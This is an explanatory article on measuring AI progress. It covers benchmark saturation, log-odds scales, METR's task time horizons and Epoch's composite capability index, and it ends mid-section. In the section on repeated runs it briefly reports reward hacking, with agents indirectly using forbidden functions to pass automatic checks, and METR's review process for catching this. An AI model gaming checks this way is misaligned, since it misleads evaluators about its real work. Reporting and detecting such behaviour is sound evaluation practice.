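# Measuring AI capability progress: composite indices and task time horizons

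## Why single benchmark scores do not show the pace of progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some benchmarks are multiple-choice exams, while others require a model to repair software or play an unfamiliar game. The result is usually a percentage, which AI companies publish when they release a new model.

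The score on any one benchmark is a poor guide to how fast AI is improving. It stays near the bottom while the test is too hard, climbs for a while, and flattens once the test is too easy, even if the models improve steadily throughout. People still tend to start from these scores because they are plentiful and go back years.

### How a benchmark wears out

Scores on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an exam covering subjects such as history, genetics and law, rose from below 50% to near the test's practical ceiling in about five years. Lee (2026) gives the scores of successive OpenAI models in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. In 2020 GPT-3 led with 43.9%, while the older GPT-2 had 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, followed by GPT-4o with 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 with 90.2% in 2025. Companies then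 stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much past 93% without cheating.

Researchers call this end state saturation, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) checked 60 text benchmarks for saturation. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error, which is the typical amount the gap would vary by chance on a test of finite length. They rated saturation as high or very high on 29 of the 60, which by their formula means a gap smaller than about 0.6 standard errors.

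That count depends on how the index is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues replaced each test's number of questions with its square root, so a test of 10,000 questions counts as 100, which makes chance differences look larger. When they used the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed. Their index also rises whenever the top models have similar scores, even if they have stalled at a low score and the test is far from saturated.

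Many benchmarks saturate early. Of those less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, and the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference to saturation either, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 went through the cycle much faster. It is a collection of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that it tested each game on ten members of the public and considered only games that at least two of them finished the first time they saw them. At the launch in March 2026, the best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5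 and Opus 4.7, still scored under 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

Then the scores took off. ARC Prize's *Results* table has OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on July 9, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on July 24, GPT-6 at 99.95% on September 2 and GPT-6.2 at 100% on November 17. For its first three months, then, the benchmark put every leading model on the floor, and since September it has put several of them at or near the ceiling. It could rank the very best models for roughly one summer. (It still sorts lesser ones: Grok 4.7 has 10% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 72%.)

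Part of the jump came from the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and runs it as an agent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize compared two scaffolds. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other uses the provider's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the provider's. It reached 96.7% with the provider's scaffold even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

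The July figure of 7.8% came from the standard scaffold, so the widely repeated comparison of 7.8% with 99.9% mixes two tests. TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had printed the comparison without this caveat. The perfect score in November also needed the provider's scaffold, as Faisal (2026) noted in *ARC Prize 2026*. On the standard scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, which is still a very large gain for eight weeks.

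### Percentages from different tests

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020. Lee records that by April 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 had scored 44.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor to MMLU. The scores are almost the same, even though Gemini 3.1 is far more capable than GPT-3.

Scoring rules also differ between benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3 percentages measure how efficiently an AI completes levels, not the share of games it wins. For each level, the ARC Prize Foundation divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. Later levels carry more weight. An agent that finishes every level with twice the human number of actions therefore scores 25%. An agent that matches human efficiency on the first three levels of every five-level game but never finishes the last two scores 40%, even though it solves fewer levels.

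Averaging many tests doesn't solve this, because the average depends on which tests a model was given. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but only Gemini has a score on ARC-AGI-3, 35%. A plain average of the available scores gives Claude 93.9% and Gemini 74.2%, entirely because Gemini was also tested on a harder benchmark. Saturated tests, meanwhile, hide real differences between models. Ten entries in ARC Prize's table tie at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but the ARC-AGI-3 scores among them range from 35% to 100% (some of that spread may again be due to scaffolds, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* mixes the two kinds).

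### What a percentage point is worth

Even within one test, a point gained at 50% and a point gained at 95% are different achievements. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the relation between ability and score with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly the score changes as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, so its score rises sharply within a narrow range of ability.

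Solving the equation for ability gives a more useful unit than the percentage point. If p is the score as a fraction, the odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the natural logarithm of the odds equals α(C − D). The log-odds therefore rise linearly with ability. At a score of 50%, the odds are 1 to 1 and the log-odds are 0. Each additional unit of log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.72. The table shows how this affects the score when the slope is 1.

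| Ability minus difficulty | Expected score | Points gained by the last unit | Standard error of the ability estimate, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 23 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 99% | 1 | 1.23 |

A rise from 50% to 73% therefore reflects the same gain in ability as a rise from 88% to 95%, although the first adds 23 points and the second adds 7. The table is symmetric around 50%, so below that level each equal gain in ability adds more points than the one before.

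A test measures ability most precisely near the middle of its range, as the last column shows. On a test of n independent questions, chance gives the score p a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by the steepness of the curve at that point, p(1 − p), gives the standard error in ability, 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). Chance noise in the score shrinks towards the ends of the range, but the curve flattens faster, so the uncertainty in ability grows. At 99%, it is larger than one unit of ability.

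On real tests, guessing raises the floor and faulty questions lower the ceiling. On MMLU, with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of about 93%, the middle of the curve is near 59%. The move from GPT-4's 86.4% to GPT-4.1's 90.2% is then a gain of 0.9 units of log-odds, not much less than the 1.1 units between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But the gain would be only 0.6 units with a ceiling of 95%, and 1.8 with a ceiling of 91%. The estimate of two years of progress therefore varies about threefold depending on how many answer keys are wrong, which is a clear sign of saturation.

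The same conversion changes how progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks. The best score rose from 0.5% at launch to 7.8% in July and, on the standard scaffold, to 62.7% in September. The second rise is more than seven times the first in percentage points, but the two are nearly equal in log-odds, at 2.8 and 3.0 units. This comparison is rough because the score is a squared efficiency, not a share of correct answers. All such conversions also assume that one number can represent a model's ability. Ho and colleagues adopt this assumption for simplicity but concede that it is not really true.

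### Ranks, equal steps and ratios

Converting scores to log-odds corrects for uneven units within one test, but it doesn't put two tests on the same scale, because each has its own difficulty and slope (how quickly scores rise with capability). Numbers can show the pace of progress only on certain kinds of scale.

Raw benchmark scores are only an ordinal measure of ability, meaning that they rank models. The model with the higher score is probably more capable, but the same gap in scores can represent different gaps in ability. The pace of progress is the change in ability divided by the time it took, so it can't be calculated from ordinal scores.

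On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal differences, but the zero point is arbitrary. In degrees Celsius, for example, a warming of ten degrees is twice a warming of five, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. The research group Epoch AI intends its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model, to work the same way, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Such a scale can show whether progress was faster this year than last year, but not whether one model is 10% more capable than another.

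A ratio scale also has a natural zero, and time is an example. Lee calculates that the programming tasks GPT-5 could complete take people 5,400 times as long as those GPT-2 could complete (three hours versus two seconds). This ratio is the same in any unit of time, but it doesn't show whether the longer tasks are also 5,400 times as hard.

### Reading a trend

Most charts of AI progress follow the best model to date, keeping only models that beat every earlier release. This removes small and cheap models, which were never meant to set records. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) finds that the record on a single benchmark can show continuous growth, stagnation, or stagnation followed by a burst. On ARC-AGI-3, the record stagnated and then rose in a burst.

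Ho and colleagues found that the record score on a combined scale of ability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions, provided its assumptions hold. The interval accounts only for chance variation, so a badly chosen set of tests can put all of it in the wrong place.

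Trends in task length usually appear on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The step from one minute to two minutes is as tall as the step from one hour to two hours, and a quantity that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line. This keeps small values readable when estimates span a wide range. Lee lists estimates from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On an ordinary axis ten centimetres high, GPT-4 would sit about half a millimetre above zero. The logarithmic axis also makes large uncertainties look modest. The confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available, leaving little evidence of where its ability stopped.

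To compare models across tests and years, an analyst has to know how hard each test or task is. The two main ways to estimate difficulty are from the scores of the AI models themselves, as composite indices do, and from the time skilled people take, as the evaluator METR does for its time horizons. A third view is that both kinds of test leave out too much of what makes real jobs hard, and that analysts should observe the work itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* takes this approach. It reports that the estimated success rate of the company's own agents on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

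## The case for task time horizons

A time horizon expresses what an AI model can do as an amount of human work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gives the same software tasks to skilled people and to AI agents. It records how long the people take and estimates the task length at which an agent's chance of success falls to one half. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, so METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours.

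The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR has about 30 staff and is funded mainly by philanthropic grants. AI companies give it free computing credits but no money. Many people outside the research community follow its chart of time horizons against release dates, including investors looking for signs that the boom is speeding up or slowing down.

METR argues first that its unit, the time a task takes a human, is easy to understand. Most people can picture an afternoon's work, but few know what a score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 means. Hours also put very different models on one scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, partly because no existing benchmark could compare GPT-2 with Claude 3.7. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), a paper from outside METR, argues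 that human time makes very different kinds of task comparable, and takes the clear trend in the results as a sign that the measure captures something real.

Time horizons also have no maximum, whereas a percentage score stops at 100. There is always a longer task, up to projects that take a person years. A particular set of tasks can still be too short, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. Researchers can add longer tasks and keep measuring in hours, whereas replacing a saturated exam means starting a new percentage scale.

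Finally, time horizons matter for delegation, because people hand over work in pieces, and the length of piece an agent can manage limits how much of a project they can give it. Kwa and colleagues single out a horizon of one month, which they count as 167 working hours. New employees typically finish onboarding and start producing value after about that long, so an agent with a one-month horizon might be able to acquire the background knowledge that a job requires. They also cite Richard Ngo's argument that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people on month-long tasks could write large applications, found companies and make scientific discoveries.

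Forecasters like the measure because it is easy to extrapolate. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin quotes that praise in *Against the METR graph* to dispute it, arguing that the tasks are too contrived to be very informative about such systems. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the recent tenfold yearly growth in time horizons will slow, but still treats it as a sign that artificial general intelligence may be about three years away.

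Even large errors in the horizons can have a limited effect on such forecasts. If every horizon is ten times too long, the error amounts to about 3.3 doublings. With a doubling time of seven months, correcting it makes each forecast date just under two years later. An error in the doubling time matters more because its effect grows with every doubling. This is why METR and its readers care more about the slope of the line than about any single point on it.

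### The tasks and the people who timed them

The March 2025 paper used 170 tasks from three collections. Of these, 97 came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) and cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take from one minute to 30 hours. Another seven came from RE-Bench and are machine learning research problems, each with an eight-hour limit for human participants. METR wrote the other 66, called software atomic actions, to measure early models that could not complete longer tasks. These take between one and 30 seconds.

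One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor.

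Many benchmark builders keep only the questions that current models get wrong, which biases any comparison with people. HCAST's designers aimed for realistic tasks that a professional with a few years' experience could do. The very short tasks were written without knowledge of any model's results on them.

To time the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. On HCAST they earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR's own employees timed the very short tasks with a purpose-built web application, since the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every measurement. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. They had no usable timing for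 21 HCAST tasks, so they estimated the length of those themselves.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times. If they took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary mean is two and a half. One very slow person therefore affects the geometric mean less. Kwa and colleagues found that human times were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that the geometric mean predicted the models' success better than the ordinary mean. Every RE-Bench task instead counts as eight hours, and the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

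Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the remaining times may come only from the quickest and most able people. The effect is worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half the people succeeded, and it makes the models' horizons too short. Kwa and colleagues still dropped the failures because many had little to do with difficulty. Their pay scheme rewarded people for guessing or giving up early and moving on to the next task.

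Unfamiliarity has the opposite effect, because people new to a task take longer. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of the recordings and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR therefore thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long professionals take in their everyday work.

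### From repeated runs to one number

To test a model, METR first connects it to a scaffold and tries it on a small development set, fixing failures unrelated to its ability. It then runs the agent several times on each task in the main set, because the same agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. The 2025 paper used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six.

METR next checks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing what the task required. One RE-Bench task, for example, is to build a text model without certain standard functions, and agents have sometimes used those functions indirectly, in ways an automatic check can't catch. Language models, keyword searches and METR's staff all flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. METR also checks that the agent had a large enough budget of tokens,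 the units of text a model reads and writes. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

Each run then counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, the pass mark represents human performance. METR fits a logistic curve to the results for each agent:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. The data include t and the outcomes, and the fit finds the h and β that match them best. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is 50%.

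This is the curve from the previous section, with log h as the model's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. It resembles the models of item response theory (IRT), which educational testers use to estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. IRT models estimate difficulty from the test-takers' answers, whereas METR bases it on how long tasks take people. A task's difficulty therefore doesn't change when a new AI model is added to the comparison. This approach assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI models.

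The assumption holds fairly well on these tasks. When Kwa and colleagues plotted the models' success rate against the logarithm of task length, a straight line accounted for about 80% of the variation. The models also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. But two tasks of the same length can differ widely in difficulty for a model.

HCAST includes groups of similar tasks, such as making crossword puzzles of different sizes. An agent that is good at crosswords will pass most of those tasks, so a large group could dominate the fit. Kwa and colleagues call each group a family and weight every task by one over the square root of its family's size. In a family of nine, each task has a weight of one third and the whole family counts as three tasks.

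The margin of error comes from a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study by drawing at random from the data already collected. The bootstrap draws task families, then tasks within those families, then individual runs, and can draw the same item more than once. It then recalculates the horizons and the trend, and repeats the whole process 10,000 times. The confidence interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. A draw with more easy tasks than usual raises every model's horizon together but barely changes the slope of the trend line, so the trend is more certain than any one model's horizon.

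Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for their human participants. It was around 1.5 hours, even though METR had paid them for up to eight hours per task. This was slightly less than the horizon of OpenAI's o3, the best model in the paper. The authors think the human figure is artificially low because participants had an incentive to give up early. Even so, the result is a good reason not to read "a two-hour horizon" as "as good as a person with two hours".

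### From a 50% horizon to an 80% horizon

Half is a low standard for most work, so METR also reports the length of task at which an agent should succeed 80% of the time. This comes from the same curve. With natural logarithms, the formula above says that the odds of success are (h/t)^β. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, which gives:

(h/t)^β = 4, and therefore t = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A smaller β means a flatter curve and a wider gap between the two. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

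The gap is wider for Claude Opus 4.6. Its 50% horizon is about 12 hours and its 80% horizon is a little over one hour, a ratio of about ten. Solving for β gives roughly 0.6. As a check, (1/4)^(1/0.6) is 0.099, and 12 hours times 0.099 is 71 minutes. The table compares the success rates this curve implies with those of a hypothetical model that has the same 50% horizon but a steeper curve.

| Length of task for a person | Opus 4.6 (β about 0.6) | Same horizon, β = 1 |
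|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 92% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 75% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 23% |
| 167 hours | 17% | 7% |

The imaginary model is more dependable on short tasks, with an 80% horizon of three hours, and worse on very long ones. The last two rows go beyond the longest task in the 2025 suite, so they show only what the curve implies. The 50% and 80% horizons can rank two models differently. A model with a 50% horizon of six hours, half that of Opus 4.6, and a β of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 90 minutes, which is longer than Opus 4.6's.

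The same formula puts Opus 4.6's 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them properly would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result completely. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that reliability is the main weakness of generative AI and that a chart of 50% success doesn't address it. The 80% horizon partly meets this objection, since it shows how far reliability lags and whether it is improving. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, about the same pace as the 50% horizon at 207 days, but nobody has shown that the 99% horizon keeps that pace too.

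### The trend in the March 2025 paper

Kwa and colleagues tested 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025, and four slightly behind them. They plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds and o3 had one of 110 minutes. That is nearly 12 doublings in about six years, slightly faster than the fitted trend because o3's horizon is above the line.

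To see what had improved, the researchers read the records of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from 2023 and 32 by o1, an OpenAI model released in December 2024. GPT-4 repeated a failed action in 12 of its runs, compared with two for o1. But o1 gave up too early more often, in 16 runs compared with eight for GPT-4. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because o1 succeeded more often and its failures therefore came from harder tasks. The drop in repeated mistakes still fits the researchers' explanation that longer horizons come largely from better error recovery, reasoning and tool use.

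Extending the trend line gave a one-month horizon around mid-2029. Using only the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 moved the date to 2027 or even late 2026, but that trend was based on seven models. Kwa and colleagues considered both dates naive extrapolations. They thought most of the uncertainty came from factors the calculation left out, such as possible changes to the trend and whether results on test tasks carry over to real work.

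### Messier tasks and real code

The tasks are tidier than most jobs. A program checks every answer, no task involves dealing with another agent, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. To test whether this inflated the models' results, Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources, novelty and a changing environment. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance rose at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

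That result is encouraging for METR's case. If messiness lowers all horizons by a constant factor, progress on real work follows the same trend with a delay. However, the test could only compare tasks within the suite. All of them had automatic scoring and none involved other agents, so the researchers couldn't test whether the trend holds when those conditions change.

METR also repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. Time horizons again grew exponentially, doubling about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. Part of the difference may arise because the benchmark's makers estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. On the easiest tasks, METR's contractors took much longer than these estimates. Underestimating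 the length of easy tasks makes weak models' horizons too short, which makes the trend steeper.

In a third check, METR gave five recent issues from an internal code repository to contractors and to three AI models. The code's maintainers judged the results as they would judge a colleague's work. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Another took the maintainer 20 minutes and the contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's work still needed changes. Overall, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers.

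The models' success rates matched the predictions from their horizons only when the researchers measured each issue by how long it took contractors. The models did worse than predicted when the researchers used maintainers' times instead. A horizon therefore reflects how long tasks take a capable newcomer to the code. If the same ratio of contractor to maintainer time held for Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon would equal between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours of work by someone who knows the code well. Five issues are too few to establish the exact ratio, but a gap this large matters to anyone estimating staff savings from horizons.

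### Horizons in other domains

METR later estimated horizons for other kinds of work, including work covered by benchmarks outside its own suite, and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed in length. It expects a single model's horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model that can handle half a day of programming might then manage only minutes, or less, of some other kind of work.

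In some of these areas, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* mentions that AI can fail at spatial reasoning and intuitive physics tasks that people do easily, and can quickly finish some tasks that would take people extremely long. A time horizon is much less meaningful for such tasks.

The similar trends support a narrower version of METR's case. They suggest that exponential growth isn't limited to software, and they give forecasters some reason to expect weaker areas to follow with a delay. The delay depends on how much shorter the time horizon is in those areas. A horizon 100 times shorter is between six and seven doublings behind, or almost four years at seven months per doubling. The software chart doesn't show this gap, so forecasters need separate measurements for other areas, such as office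 work.

### The suite of November 2026

By early 2026 the tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. METR had enlarged the suite in January, as TH1.1, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. METR published another version, TH2, on November 20, 2026. In the accompanying report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude that these capabilities are becoming more difficult to measure.

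The new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The lengths of the added long tasks are estimates. Timing people on such long tasks is slow and expensive, and METR acknowledged that even in TH1.1 it had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

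On TH2, the horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. The original paper's seven-month doubling time implies a little more than threefold growth a year. The two figures cover different models and tasks, so the difference between them doesn't by itself measure acceleration.

TH2 also added tasks that require judgement, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

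These results bear on what the messiness test left open. In March 2025, a program could check the answer to every task in the main suite. Developers can use the same kind of check to train a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and such training has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. This training is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to show, as when a researcher chooses what to study next. METR's original tasks are therefore the kind on which training works best, and horizons may rise faster on them than on other tasks.

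Two exercises can't establish how large the gap is or whether it is closing. They don't yet show a trend, and the result of the first depends on what METR's own staff consider useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI evaluations, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. The doubling time of 3.6 months applies to work with checkable results. A forecaster who extends it to research as a whole has to argue separately that models' judgement will improve as quickly.

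### Common misreadings

The hours in a 12-hour horizon are the time a person would need, not the time the agent spends working. METR uses human time as a measure of difficulty. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Running all night on an easy task doesn't show that an agent has a long horizon.

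A 12-hour time horizon does not mean that the agent can do any job that takes 12 hours. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In May 2026, METR's estimate of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview set off alarm on social media. Marcus pointed out that a model with that horizon might still be unable to watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole than when it relied on automatic tests.

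People also disagree about whether the 50% means that the model always succeeds on half the tasks of that length or that it has an even chance on each of them. METR's results for GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes, fall between the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

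When a user delegates tasks to a model, trying again helps only with the mixed third. A user who could recognise a good result and repeat the attempt as often as needed would raise GPT-5's success rate across the whole group from about half to about two thirds. The remaining third would still need a person or a better model, and the user can't identify those tasks from the horizon alone.

Finally, many short tasks don't add up to a long one. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide the problems among themselves and finish in an hour. METR counts a task as long when it involves work such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

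## The case for composite indices

A composite index combines models' existing scores on many benchmarks, in many subjects, into one number per model. This requires no human timing, whereas METR has to pay skilled people to do timed tasks before it can calculate a time horizon. Most of the tasks it has timed are in software.

The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch launched it in October 2025 because saturation had made it hard to compare the leading models on any single benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025*. The method comes from the *Rosetta Stone* paper, which Ho and colleagues at Epoch wrote with two researchers from Google DeepMind. DeepMind funded the research, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product to which Epoch holds all rights.

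The main argument for a composite index is that it stays useful for longer than any single test. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, can't separate GPT-2 from the original GPT, because both would score zero. WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, can't separate o1 from o3, because both would get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues combined easy, medium and hard tests in one calculation, so saturated tests still help to rank weak models while newer ones rank strong models. Epoch therefore called the index saturation-proof in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and pointed out that it can also compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

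An index also covers more than software. The ECI's tests include mathematics, graduate-level science questions, coding, visual puzzles and questions about images. Ho and colleagues concede that the tests still lean towards mathematics and reasoning and are far from covering all economically useful work.

Finally, the method is easy to run and assumes little about how AI improves. The original calculation takes a few seconds and doesn't need volunteers to vote on answers. It uses no training costs, task lengths or release dates. Because release dates aren't an input, the nearly straight-line rise in the record score over time is an empirical finding.

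### Item response theory

The statistics come from item response theory (IRT), which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams. *Regularized Bayesian calibration and scoring of the WD-FAB IRT model* (Chang, Porcino and colleagues, 2020) applies IRT to a questionnaire on work disability.

Suppose two students each get 12 out of 20, but on different exams. The one who took the harder exam is probably the better student, but nobody knows in advance which exam was harder. IRT estimates this from the answers. A question is hard if able students tend to miss it, and a student is able if they tend to get hard questions right. Because each estimate depends on the other, IRT estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, by finding the values that best fit the whole table of results.

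The ECI puts AI models in place of the students and whole benchmarks in place of the questions, and uses the same logistic function σ as before:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The subscripts m and b stand for a model and a benchmark. C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI, and D_b and α_b are the benchmark's difficulty and slope.

Textbook IRT works with right and wrong answers to single questions. Ho and colleagues instead use each model's average score on a benchmark, because nothing more detailed is published for many benchmarks. A drawback of using averages is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would roughly double its weight, even with the same answers.

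### Linking models that share no benchmark

Two imaginary tests, X and Y, both have a slope of 1. Model A takes only X and scores 27%. Model B takes both, scoring 73% on X and 27% on Y. Model C takes only Y and scores 73%.

In log-odds, 27% is −1 and 73% is +1. The results on X therefore put B two units above A, and the results on Y put C two units above B, so C is four units above A. B's two scores also show that Y is two units harder than X. The equation then predicts two results that nobody has measured, about 95% for C on X and about 5% for A on Y.

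Real tests have different slopes, so one linking model isn't enough. If two models take both tests, the gap between their log-odds on each test equals that test's slope times the difference in their capability. Dividing the gap on X by the gap on Y therefore gives the ratio of X's slope to Y's. Each additional model that takes both tests provides a check on the result.

Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists real scores on three mathematics tests that form such a chain. Two of these are GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a competition for strong secondary-school students.

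| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 17% | – | – | 98.4 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – | 125.7 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | – | 87% | 25% | 150.0 |

Llama 2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, shares no test with GPT-5 here, but GPT-4 shares one with each of them. This link is weak because GPT-4 got nearly everything right on one test and nearly everything wrong on the other. Both scores are on flat parts of the curve, where a small difference in score implies a large difference in capability. On Mock AIME, the difference between 0.5% and 1.5% amounts to 1.1 units of log-odds, or about four ECI points at the slope these scores imply. No other model that was scored on both tests had a middling result on both. The full calculation is more reliable because it also uses more than 30 other benchmarks, including some of intermediate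 difficulty. An index can compare any two models, but the quality of the comparison depends on the tests that connect them.

### Equal difficulty, different slopes

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

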